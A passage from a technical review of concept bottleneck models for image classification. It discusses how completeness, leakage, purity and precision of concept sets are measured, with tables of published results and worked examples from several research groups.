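| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly was 99 per cent accurate. The completeness score of 100 random concepts is therefore 0.58 with hard values and 0.87 with soft ones. An oracle label predictor would not reveal the problem, because even the hard values contain information about the label. All the weights are positive, so each concept roughly measures how much ink a digit contains. A 0 or a 6 usually takes more ink than a 1 or a 7, which is probably why the concepts are useful at all.

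The control is to repeat the test with the same number of random concepts. If the named concepts score no higher, their completeness score is not evidence that their meaning matters.

### Limiting the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts a model can use for each class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class in a linear label predictor. If a model uses 4, 5 and 6 concepts for its three classes, its NEC is 5, however many concepts are in the full set. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can check every concept behind a decision.

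The table gives accuracy at this setting. The last column replaces CLIP's image encoder with ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, and LaBo works only with CLIP. VLG-CBM is the researchers' own model.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.55% | 29.52% | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| LF-CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 31.35% | 53.51% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 41.97% | not tested |
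| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 60.38% | 75.79% |

With CLIP, the limit separates random directions from named concepts fairly well. With ResNet-18, a classifier using random directions identifies more than two thirds of the birds, 15 percentage points more than one using LF-CBM's named concepts. One likely reason is that ResNet-18 had already been trained on the bird species, so many directions in its activations help to separate them. The limit also applies to each class separately, so the classifier can use the five most helpful of 512 random directions for each species. A low NEC reduces the problem, but researchers still need to report the result for random directions as well.

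Models with the same NEC can also differ in their total number of concepts. Yan and colleagues' model, LM4CV, connects every concept to every class, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts for all 200 species. It identified 3.63 per cent of the birds. This is weak evidence about the quality of its concepts, since five yes-or-no concepts could distinguish at most 32 species.

Displaying only a few concepts is no substitute for limiting them in training. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49 per cent of LF-CBM's predictions changed, as did 81 per cent of LaBo's. For VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5, 0.12 per cent changed.

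### The choice of label predictor

The completeness score is defined by the best possible mapping from concepts to predictions, but researchers can test only the mappings they train, often a linear classifier or a two-layer network. If a better mapping exists, the measured score is too low.

Suppose the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The concepts determine the label, so their completeness score should be 1. But no straight line separates the two positive combinations from the two negative ones, so the best linear predictor gets three of the four right and scores (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, the weights that minimise the loss are all zero, so every case gets a probability of 0.5 and the measured completeness is 0.

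A two-layer network can represent this rule, but it may have too few units for a more complex one, or training may end at a poor solution. Researchers can check by training larger predictors until accuracy on new images stops rising. They should choose the predictor using a separate set of images, because picking the one with the best test result would inflate the score.

#### Two linear steps in a row

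Tapli and colleagues raise a different objection to linear predictors. Many recent CBMs, including LF-CBM, compute the concept scores as a linear function of an image's features *z* and then compute the label as a linear function of the scores. Two linear steps are equivalent to one:

*W*_label(*W*_concepts *z*) = (*W*_label *W*_concepts)*z* = *Wz*

Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They argue that the concept layer is mathematically redundant and that such a model behaves like an ordinary linear probe, regardless of which concepts it uses.

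This claim is too strong for small concept sets. With ten concepts and 2,048 image features, the matrix *W* can use only ten directions, and the concepts determine which ones. But the ImageNet experiment used 4,751 relevant concepts and 2,500 random strings, both more than the 2,048 features from the ResNet-50 network.

To solve the problem, Tapli and colleagues replace the linear concept predictor with a two-layer network that sets negative intermediate values to zero, so the model can no longer collapse into a linear probe. When random strings replaced the relevant concepts, the new model's accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell by about 25 percentage points, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

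The remedy makes accuracy more sensitive to the concepts, but meaningless strings still score well. The non-linear model reached about 85 per cent accuracy with relevant concepts, so it must have reached about 60 per cent with random strings. The random strings' completeness score is therefore roughly (0.60 − 0.01)/(0.913 − 0.01) = 0.65.

Non-linearity alone is also not enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a reversible function such as tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, preserves all the information in the scores. A sufficiently flexible label predictor can undo the function and recover the image features.

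### Too many concepts for the number of images

A large concept set can also appear complete because the dataset is small. Suppose someone tosses 20 coins for each of 1,000 X-rays, half of them severe and half mild, and records the results as concepts. The tosses are unrelated to severity, so the true remaining entropy is 1 bit.

Twenty coins have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, and 1,000 X-rays form 499,500 pairs. The expected number of pairs with the same pattern is 499,500/1,048,576 = 0.48, so every X-ray probably has its own pattern. A naive estimate uses the label's entropy within each pattern. A pattern with one X-ray has only one label, so its entropy is 0 and the coins look like a complete concept set.

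The table shows the average naive estimate for 1,000 X-rays. The correct value is 1 bit in every row.

| Coins | Possible patterns | Estimated entropy left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.37 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0005 bits |

Soft scores make this worse. If a concept score is a random decimal, nearly every X-ray has a different value, so a single meaningless concept is enough to bring the naive estimate to zero.

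Researchers can prevent this error by training the label predictor on one set of images and measuring its accuracy on a held-out set. A predictor that had memorised the 1,000 coin patterns would find a match for only about one in 1,000 new X-rays. It would guess the rest and be right about half the time, which gives a completeness score of 0. All of a patient's X-rays have to be in the same set, or the predictor may recognise the patient.

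Small datasets can also make the held-out score too low. If the label depends on a complicated combination of 20 concepts, 1,000 training images may not be enough to learn the rule, and the concept set will then look incomplete. Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of training images helps detect this. If accuracy is still rising when all the images are used, the score is probably too low.

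The shuffling test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* suggests another check, which is to randomly reassign the concept values among the images and recalculate the estimate. Shuffling the coin tosses would leave the naive estimate near zero, which shows that the estimate did not depend on how the concepts relate to the labels.

### Concept labels that reveal the class

Held-out testing does not help if the concept labels depend on the class. Suppose someone tosses the 20 coins once for each of 200 bird species and gives every bird of a species the same result. The 200 species form 19,900 pairs, so the chance that at least two species share a pattern is about 2 per cent. If all the patterns differ, a list matching each pattern to its species identifies the species of every bird, including those in new photographs, so the coin tosses meet the definition of completeness for the task.

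In the standard bird labels, too, all birds of a species share the same 112 majority-vote values, so the concept values are a function of the label, *c* = φ(*y*). If φ gives each species a different combination, the concepts determine the species and H(*Y*|*C*) = 0. This is why an oracle label predictor gets every bird right. It would do so even if the annotators had confused beaks with tails, as long as each species still had a different combination.

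Labels for individual photographs avoid this circularity. Yan and colleagues found that a linear classifier using all 312 attributes labelled this way identified 47.4 per cent of the birds, while CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes gave 52.6 per cent. The 47.4 per cent probably understates what the attributes could achieve, because the annotations contain many errors. Such errors are common. Skirzyński and colleagues mark six of the ten datasets that CBM papers use most as having noisy concept labels, and they could not check a seventh, the knee X-rays.

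Automatic annotation can also introduce class information into the concept labels. To label images for VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model list concepts for each class, then ran an object detector to find those concepts only in images of that class. If "red breast" is only on the robin's list, the detector never looks for it in other birds, so they are all labeled as lacking it. Each "present" label then identifies a robin, even if the detector made a mistake. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also attributes leakage in VLG-CBM to this dependence on the class.

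#### Random and systematic errors

Annotation errors do less damage if they are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained CBMs to sort drawings of single objects into 36 classes using shape, colour and texture. They tested both the usual trained label predictor and one that applied the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts.

| Source of the training labels for concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
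|---|---|---|---|
| True values with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All three models look complete if researchers train the label predictor on the models' scores. With the correct rule instead, VLG-CBM did little better than chance, which is 3 per cent. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the detector, which was trained on natural images and missed many of the concepts in the drawings.

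Faulty labels move a linear concept predictor away from the correct solution during training only to the extent that the label errors correlate with the image features. Random errors matter less because they largely cancel out over many images. But if an annotator marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, the errors do not cancel, and the concept predictor learns to detect water.

### The baseline

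A completeness score compares the accuracy achieved using the concepts with a reference accuracy, so a reference that is too low can hide a missing concept. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, the black-box network reached 88 per cent, while a CBM with the right concepts reached 92 per cent after perfect corrections. A CBM whose concept set lacked the general shape of the foot reached 85.7 per cent, only 2.3 points below the black-box network.

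If guessing is right half the time, the incomplete set has a completeness score of (0.857 − 0.5)/(0.88 − 0.5) = 0.94 relative to the black-box baseline and 0.85 relative to the CBM with the right concepts. The right concepts would score 1.11 against the black-box baseline. A score above 1 is a sign that the baseline is too weak, because the baseline is supposed to represent the best achievable accuracy. Training several strong baselines and using the best reduces the risk of a weak baseline.

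Wrong task labels can shift the score too. Suppose 10 per cent of the yes-or-no labels in a test set are wrong at random. A predictor with a true accuracy of *a* then has a measured accuracy of 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*, so a perfect predictor appears to be right 90 per cent of the time. If the formula uses a reference accuracy of 1, a complete concept set gets a score of (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 instead of 1.

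Measuring the baseline on the same faulty labels solves this problem. If the concepts allow a true accuracy of 0.8 and the baseline reaches 0.9, the correct score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. On the faulty labels, the measured accuracies are 0.74 and 0.82, so the score is 0.24/0.32, which is still 0.75.

The errors no longer cancel if they follow a pattern visible in the X-rays. If annotators tend to grade X-rays from an older machine as severe, a black-box network can learn to make the same errors. Bone spurs and joint narrowing do not reveal which machine took the X-ray, so their completeness score falls even if they fully determine the true grade.

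### A different dataset

A concept set is complete only for a particular distribution of inputs. "Black" and "furry" were enough to distinguish polar bears, brown bears, computers and air conditioners, but were no longer enough when televisions were added.

The robots with unfamiliar feet show how this can happen without a new class. The six concepts for foot shape were enough to determine whether a foot was pointed or flat in every training image, but not for the 40 per cent of test robots whose feet had other shapes. Held-out images from the training distribution would not have shown this problem, because they would have contained the same six shapes.

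Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of a concept embedding model captured the missing information. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet correctly distinguished pointed feet from flat ones 99 per cent of the time. When classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet were tested on robots with unfamiliar feet, they were right between 30 and 90 per cent of the time. The vectors therefore contained the missing information, but the label predictor could not reliably learn to use it from the training data.

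The concept predictor can fail on new data even if the concepts remain sufficient. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one on abstract patterns and then used it on the drawings with 36 classes, where its concept accuracy fell from 98 to 77 per cent. A label predictor trained on the drawings still classified all of them correctly, while the correct rule classified only 21 per cent correctly.

They propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the new data. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations of the old images from those of the new ones. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the datasets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. This estimate correlated at above 0.9 with the concept predictors' errors on new data. However, the comparison involved only four datasets, and a large difference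 may be harmless if it concerns something unrelated to the concepts, such as brightness.

### Checking relevance before training

CBM-Suite includes a measure that researchers can calculate before they train a CBM. It is based on the idea that a few relevant concepts should stand out for each image, whereas irrelevant ones should all score about equally. Tapli and colleagues calculate it as follows:

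1. A vision-language model scores every concept for an image, and the researchers put the scores on a common scale.
2. They keep the 100 highest scores and convert them into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. They calculate the entropy of the shares and average it over all images.

The entropy is in nats instead of bits, so 100 equal shares give ln 100 = 4.61. Lower values are better. A second version averages the scores within each class before calculating the entropy. The table gives the first version, using a vision-language model called SAIL.

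| Concept set | ImageNet, 100 classes | Birds | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

An entropy of 3.66 is equivalent to an even spread over *e*^3.66 ≈ 39 concepts, and 4.50 to an even spread over 90. The gap is much smaller for the birds, where the equivalent numbers are 74 for the relevant concepts and 89 for those from Roman law.

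The measure works less well with other vision-language models. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats the test with CLIP and two further models. With CLIP, Roman law gets a better (lower) score than the relevant concepts for birds (4.422 against 4.456) and for places (4.472 against 4.482). Across all four models and three datasets, Roman law scores better than the relevant set in 4 of 12 comparisons. This contradicts the supplement's conclusion that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across all models and datasets.

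The bird results may also contain a copying error. For three of the four vision-language models, the values are identical to the last digit in both versions of the measure, although the two calculations differ.

Even where the entropy measure works, a low value indicates that the concepts are relevant, not that they are complete. A bank of broad concepts such as "dog", "vehicle" and "building" could have low entropy, because one of them would stand out in each photograph, but it could not distinguish a poodle from a terrier. The measure is therefore more useful for rejecting a concept bank before training than for deciding whether the bank is sufficient.

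### Benchmarks with known completeness

On real data, nobody knows for certain which concepts determine the label, so Skirzyński and colleagues generate datasets from a rule they choose. They can then remove a concept, knowing exactly what is missing, and test whether a method detects the gap or compensates for it.

Their robots have nine body parts with two main forms each, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each main form of the foot comes in five varieties and each form of the hand in three, for a total of 512 × 5 × 3 = 7,680 robots. The researchers decide which parts affect the robot's type, how common each part is and which varieties the training images leave out. They can also present the robots as images, text or tables. The tables give the true concept values, so the researchers can separate the effect of a missing concept from that of poor detection.

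In the main experiment, the complete set had seven concepts. The incomplete set replaced the general foot shape with the six familiar varieties, so it had 12 concepts but less of the necessary information. None of the four types of CBM tested could compensate for the missing information. Even after perfect corrections, their accuracy was between 84.3 and 87.6 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the black-box network.

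The concept set in the Sudoku task is complete, because a board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true. The set is also larger than necessary. If all three blocks in a horizontal band are valid, every digit appears three times in the band. If two of the band's rows are also valid, the third must contain each digit once. The same argument applies to columns, so 21 of the 27 concepts are enough, and removing the other six would not lower a correctly measured completeness score.

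A complete set of concepts can still give poor predictions if the model often gets the concepts wrong. If each board has 27 concepts and the model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then 24 per cent of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷) have at least one wrong concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the images harder to read, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

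## How the three criteria pull against one another

Improving a concept set by one criterion can make it worse by another. For example, expert terms can make a set of bird concepts more complete, but fewer people will recognise those terms. Some of these conflicts would arise in any model that used the same concepts. Others arise from how developers train their models, and a different training method can reduce or remove them.

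### Purity and completeness

An incomplete concept set limits how accurate a model with pure scores can be. Such scores contain nothing beyond the named concepts, so no label predictor using them can be more accurate than the true concept values allow. In the "at least two of three" task, the jointly trained model exceeded the 75 per cent limit only because its scores for *A* and *B* also encoded *C*. The conflict between purity and accuracy is therefore unavoidable while *C* is missing. Adding *C* removes the conflict, because accurate, pure scores for all three concepts determine the label.

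Training can add to the loss of accuracy. Hard CBMs have purer scores than soft ones, but their accuracy collapsed on PartImageNet, which has poor concept coverage. On Pascal-Part, which has 89 concepts for 20 classes, Alshami and colleagues measured classification accuracy of 80 to 83 per cent for the soft models and 52, 58 and 70 per cent for the three hard ones. Missing concepts can't explain the differences among the hard models, because all three used the same concepts and predicted them with 96 or 97 per cent accuracy. At least part of the shortfall in the two weaker models must come from how they learned to use the concepts.

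#### Intervention risk

Alshami and colleagues combine three problems that could make corrections unreliable into one number:

intervention risk = leakage + (1 − grounding) + (1 − purity)

The leakage term is the concepts-task leakage score, and the other two terms are the CBM-Bench scores for grounding and purity. The three terms have equal weight in the sum because each lies between 0 and 1. In a plot of the sum against task accuracy, the soft models are riskier than the hard models but often more accurate. The researchers call the sum a heuristic that doesn't replace the individual scores.

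The terms have the same range, but they don't have equal influence. Perfect scores for rare concepts have a purity of only about 0.48, so a flawless model could still have a risk of 0.52. Hard models also have an advantage on leakage, because a yes-or-no score contains at most 1 bit of information, while a soft score can contain more. The label for 200 equally common bird species has 7.6 bits, so a hard model's leakage can't exceed 1/7.6 = 0.13.

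The grounding term is the least stable. On Pascal-Part, it adds 0.93 or 0.94 to every model's risk, so it hardly separates them. On the birds, it adds 0.72 to the original CBM's risk with Grad-CAM maps but 0.35 with Guided Grad-CAM maps. That difference of 0.37 comes entirely from the choice of map, and it is larger than the leakage Skirzyński and colleagues found, which was 0.05 for an ordinary CBM and 0.11 for their worst model.

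With equal weights, the choice of map can therefore outweigh leakage, even though leakage is the best-supported term. Parisini and colleagues found that it predicted the accuracy lost in interventions on all eight of their datasets. Alshami and colleagues do not check their combined score against actual corrections, which would be the obvious way to choose the weights.

#### Minimal CBMs

The penalty in the minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues reduces I(score; input | concept), the information about the input that remains in the score once the concept's true value is known. For yes-or-no concepts, this amounts to giving each score a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

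loss = L_Y + λ L_C + γ × (score − target)², summed over the concepts

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Suppose the model encodes a missing concept by scoring 3.4 when it is true and 2.6 when it is false. Both scores miss their target by 0.4, which increases the loss. Because of the noise, the best guess from one score about whether the concept is true would be right only 66 per cent of the time. Moving the two values further apart would make the guess more accurate but increase the loss.

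The table gives pairs of percentages separated by a slash. The first is the share of uncertainty about properties outside the concept set that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The second is task accuracy. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robotic arm, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
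|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3d | 18.1 / 100 | 2.5 / 100 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage but also three quarters of the accuracy, leaving the model at about 24 per cent, level with two hard models. Almudévar and colleagues regard such losses as unavoidable when the concepts are incomplete and don't count them against the method. On photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy much less, but it also reduced leakage much less. On CIFAR-10, for example, leakage fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent, so the result doesn't show that purity can be achieved there with little loss of accuracy.

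With the weak penalty on Shapes3d, measured leakage fell to 2.5 per cent, but this figure is misleading. The model still identified every shape, although shape was not among its concepts. The measure covers only the colours of the floor and wall, which can't be used to predict the shape because the dataset contains every combination of colour and shape. The scores must therefore have encoded the shape itself.

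The targets also solve a problem with interventions, because a person who corrects a concept can set its score to 3 or −3 instead of using a percentile from the training data. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, while ordinary CBMs sometimes got worse after several of them. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, the methods performed almost equally well.

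These benefits may depend on the training settings. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, concept accuracy on the birds stayed between 95.8 and 96.3 per cent at every penalty strength. A minimal CBM that Alshami and colleagues trained on the birds reached only 72 per cent, well below the roughly 90 per cent that a model would get by always answering "absent".

#### Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models

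Galliamov and colleagues report that a penalty can make scores purer and predictions more accurate at the same time. Their objective is to maximise:

I(*Z*;*C*) + I(*C*;*Y*) − β I(*X*;*C*)

*Z* is the network's internal features, *C* here is the concept scores, *Y* is the label and *X* is the input. The last term penalises all the information the scores contain about the input, while the other two reward information about the features and the label.

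This is consistent with the limit on pure scores. If a score also encodes a missing concept that helps predict the label, the leak increases I(*C*;*Y*), so the objective may reward it. The penalty mainly discourages information that is useless for the task, such as an irrelevant background. Removing such information can improve purity without reducing accuracy.

The table gives results on the birds with one of the paper's two versions of the penalty. A lower Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is better.

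| CBM | Accuracy without penalty | With penalty | OIS without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 4.69% | 2.01% |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.4% | 4.31% | 2.59% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 3.77% | 3.58% |

The gains in accuracy don't seem to come from purer scores. The independent model gained 4.5 percentage points although its impurity barely changed, while the hard joint model became much purer and gained only 0.4 points.

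Results on other datasets vary. On aPY, another photograph dataset, the penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7 to 85.0 per cent. On AwA2, across seven models and both versions of the penalty, accuracy rose in 6 of 14 comparisons, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. The AwA2 results do not support the paper's conclusion that class accuracy was "uniformly higher".

The cause of the improvements is also uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β and found no clear pattern. The penalised models' scores contained more information about the input than ordinary CBMs' scores did, although the penalty should reduce it.

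Missing concepts affected purity more than the penalty did. When the researchers removed the more predictive half of the bird concepts, the soft joint model's OIS rose to 16.29 per cent without the penalty and 13.26 per cent with it. Even with the penalty, the model was almost three times as impure as an ordinary CBM with the full set of concepts.

The penalty made accuracy depend more on the quality of the concepts. When the researchers replaced 64 of the 112 bird concepts with random ones, accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrections fell from 65.6 to 30.5 per cent with the penalty, and from 54.4 to 32.1 per cent without it. They suggest using this kind of test to compare two concept sets for the same data.

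### Precision and completeness

Classes that look alike differ only in details, and many people don't know the words for those details. Shang and colleagues compared expert attributes with common words on the birds and on five collections of more familiar things. In the "learned" column of the table, a CBM learned the attributes from labelled images. In the next two columns, CLIP supplied the scores.

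| Dataset | Annotated attributes, learned | Same attributes, CLIP | Common words, CLIP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.1% | 63.6% | 62.4% | 72.1% |
| Animals | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Electronics | 78.3% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Fruit | 55.4% | 59.8% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 33.9% | 29.8% | 38.6% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 79.1% | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.7% |

The common words did best everywhere except on the birds, where the learned attributes were 2.7 percentage points ahead. That lead fell to 1.2 points when CLIP scored the same attributes, so more than half of it came from learning the attributes from labels. The remaining 1.2 points are weak evidence that CLIP recognised the expert terms, because its scores for meaningless words can also predict labels.

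Adding more common words to Res-CBM's initial bank raised accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on fruit and 24.3 on hairstyles, but by only 2.6 on the birds. That small gain is a better sign that common words were too coarse for the birds. Shang and colleagues suggest using a specialised list of candidate words for such tasks and describe building one as an open problem.

The conflict disappears when readers know the expert terms and the model has learned them from reliable labels. But if two species differ only in a detail that has no common name, no set of common words can separate them.

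Adding a concept that the model recognises badly can also distort the weights of the others, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), point out. In linear regression with a single concept, random errors shrink its weight by a factor of:

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

In a regression on a single concept, the concept's weight is halved if the variance of the errors in its score equals the true variance. With several correlated concepts, some of the lost weight moves to the others. Suppose that a label depends only on the colour of a bird's nape, with a true weight of 1, and that the colour of the back has a correlation of 0.8 with nape colour but no effect on the label. If the errors in the nape score have the same variance as the true nape colour and the back score is perfect, regression gives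 the nape a weight of 0.26 and the back 0.59. The explanation would then wrongly rank the back as more important than the nape.

The nape score still improves prediction, reducing the unexplained variance in the label from 36 to 26 per cent. The imprecise concept makes the set more informative, but the resulting explanation is still misleading.

### Purity and precision

Splitting a compound phrase into simple words can lose the link between a property and the part it belongs to. Replacing "red beak" with "red" and "beak" has this effect when another part of the bird is red:

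| Bird | Red | Black | Beak | Wing | Red beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red beak, black wings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black beak, red wings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No label predictor could tell these birds apart using only the four simple concepts, so the split makes the set less complete. It can also reduce precision, because most people can say whether a beak is red but may disagree about whether "red" applies to a grey bird in front of a red flower.

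As with "black animal with fur", the compound phrase "red beak" adds nothing if CLIP places it at a weighted sum of its parts. Both birds could then get the same score, and "red beak" would appear in the explanation for a bird whose beak is black. The phrase would be both impure and imprecise.

The standard bird concepts keep each property linked to its part by naming the two together, as in "yellow crown". This makes the set larger, because ten parts and twelve colours can be named separately with 22 simple words but form 120 combinations.

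This conflict is avoidable because it arises from giving each concept one score for the whole image. Separate scores for each patch, as in the completeness experiments of Yeh and colleagues, would show whether "red" and "beak" occur in the same place, but would multiply the number of scores. Shang and colleagues propose, as future work, a hierarchy in which simple concepts combine into more complex ones.

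For scores, there is little evidence that purity and precision help or harm each other. The hard models in CBM-Bench had purer scores than the soft ones, but their scores were not more reliably based on the right part of the image. On PartImageNet, their Grad-CAM grounding scores were between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for the soft models.

Giving the concept loss more weight made scores slightly purer, but this may have conflicted with precision. On birds with one altered attribute, Alshami and colleagues found that the extra weight generally helped models detect the new attribute, but the models also reported the removed one more often. Both effects would occur if the models simply marked more concepts as present, so they don't show that purity itself reduced precision.

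### How many concepts to use

Distinguishing *n* classes takes at least log₂ *n* yes-or-no concepts, rounded up, so the 200 bird species require at least 8. Shang and colleagues contrast this minimum with LaBo, which selects concepts separately for each class. With ten concepts per class, LaBo uses 1,000 for 100 classes, although seven could be enough in theory.

Real concept sets need more than the minimum because few concepts divide the classes evenly. A concept present in 10 per cent of cases has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. If all the bird concepts were that rare, identifying one of 200 equally common species, which takes 7.64 bits, would require at least 17 concepts (7.64/0.47 = 16.3, rounded up). Seventeen would be enough only if the concepts were independent.

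A minimal set of concepts also has no redundancy. Three concepts can identify eight classes, but this uses every combination, so any error gives the wrong class. If each concept score is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the model is right in 0.95³ = 86 per cent of cases. Using three separate signs for each concept and taking a majority vote raises this to 98 per cent, but the set grows from three concepts to nine. Larger sets can thus compensate for the model's poor precision, but they make explanations harder for people to follow, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with their participants.

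#### Concept-set size and training examples

The best size also depends on the amount of training data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar study this for concepts that are directions in CLIP's space. They assume that the label is an exact weighted sum of the image vector's entries and that images vary equally in every direction. For *k* concepts, *d* dimensions and *N* training examples, their formula for the expected squared error is:

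R_concepts = (1 − *N*(*d* − *k*)/((*d* + 2)(*d* − 1))) × R_baseline + *N* × (1/*d* + (*d* − *N*)/((*d* + 2)(*d* − 1))) × ε

R_baseline is the error of a linear classifier trained on the full image vectors. The misspecification ε is the size of the part of the true rule that the concepts can't express, so it is 0 for a complete set.

With 512 dimensions and 100 examples, a complete set of 50 concepts has 82 per cent of the baseline's error and a complete set of 400 has 96 per cent, so a smaller set is better if both are complete. But the coefficient of ε rises from 0.35 with 100 examples to almost 1 with 500, so missing information matters more as the number of examples grows. A redundant concept increases the error because it adds to *k* without reducing ε.

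The formula understates the advantage of a small set. It gives the error of a model that learns weights for the full image vector and then keeps only the part that the concepts can express. An ordinary label predictor learns directly from the concept scores. If one concept fully determines the label, such a predictor can find its weight from a single example and have no error, while the formula gives 99.8 per cent of the baseline's error.

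Standard regression theory gives a simpler result for a predictor trained on the concept scores. With independent, normally distributed inputs and at least two more examples than concepts, the expected error is:

ε × (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *k* − 1)

Suppose a set of 10 concepts has ε = 0.2 and a set of 100 has ε = 0.05. With 120 examples, the model's error is 0.22 using the small set and 0.31 using the large one. With 1,000 examples, the errors are 0.20 and 0.06. The larger set contains more information, but the model needs enough examples to use it.

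Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Sets of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few training images, and sets of more than 200 did better with many. A language model proposed the concepts, and the researchers discarded any whose scores hardly varied between images or that did not reduce the cross-validation error.

Leaving out a concept that helps in training can also make a model more reliable on other data. In another of their experiments, most of the cats in the training images were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, while the test images had a different mix. The researchers kept concepts about the surroundings out of the set. The concept-based model's advantage over a classifier using the full CLIP vectors grew as the imbalance in the training images increased. Including "indoors" would have made the set more informative about the training labels,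 but it would also have made the model more likely to rely on a pattern that did not hold in the test images.

#### Accuracy against concept count

Zhao and colleagues introduced the model PS-CBM together with Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA). PS-CBM reduces the number of concepts by sharing them between classes. GPT-4o generates concepts for each class from the class name and a few example images. The method discards concepts that match the images poorly, merges those with almost identical CLIP scores across the dataset, and limits how many concepts may belong to only one class.

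The table gives averages over 11 datasets for five of the nine models compared. DN-CBM is the model from *Discover-then-Name*.

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |
| DN-CBM | 77.3% | 8,192 | 53.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0% |
| LaBo | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6% |
| Res-CBM | 71.8% | 291 | 56.7% |

PS-CBM is more accurate than DN-CBM and uses one fifteenth as many concepts. Whether it is better than Res-CBM depends on how much a developer values a small concept set, which CEA represents with the exponent β. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.25. On these averages, Res-CBM would score higher than PS-CBM if β were above about 0.83. The paper gives no evidence from readers for either value.

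The minimum number of concepts, *k*, is the base of the logarithm in CEA. Changing the base doesn't affect how models rank within a dataset, because it divides every model's value by the same number. The base matters only when averaging or comparing scores across datasets. For a task with two classes, *k* is 1, and CEA is undefined because there is no logarithm to base 1.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of concepts that could belong to a single class. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed one such concept per class instead of none, and levelled off after two. CEA was highest with one such concept per class.

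That gain may come partly from making the concepts less pure. As in VLG-CBM, a concept can count as present in a training image only if the image's class is on the concept's list. If "webbed feet" is listed only for frogs, the concept predictor can do well by learning to recognise frogs.

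## Ways to supply what a concept set lacks

When developers can't annotate a missing concept, they can pass the missing information to the label predictor through an unnamed side channel, store it in richer representations of the existing concepts, or search for it and name it. All three usually raise accuracy, but only naming can make the concept set itself more complete.

### Side channels

The hybrid post-hoc CBM (PCBM-h) has a very simple side channel. It starts from a trained PCBM, which predicts the label from CLIP's scores for ConceptNet words, and adds a second linear classifier *R* that receives the whole image vector *v*:

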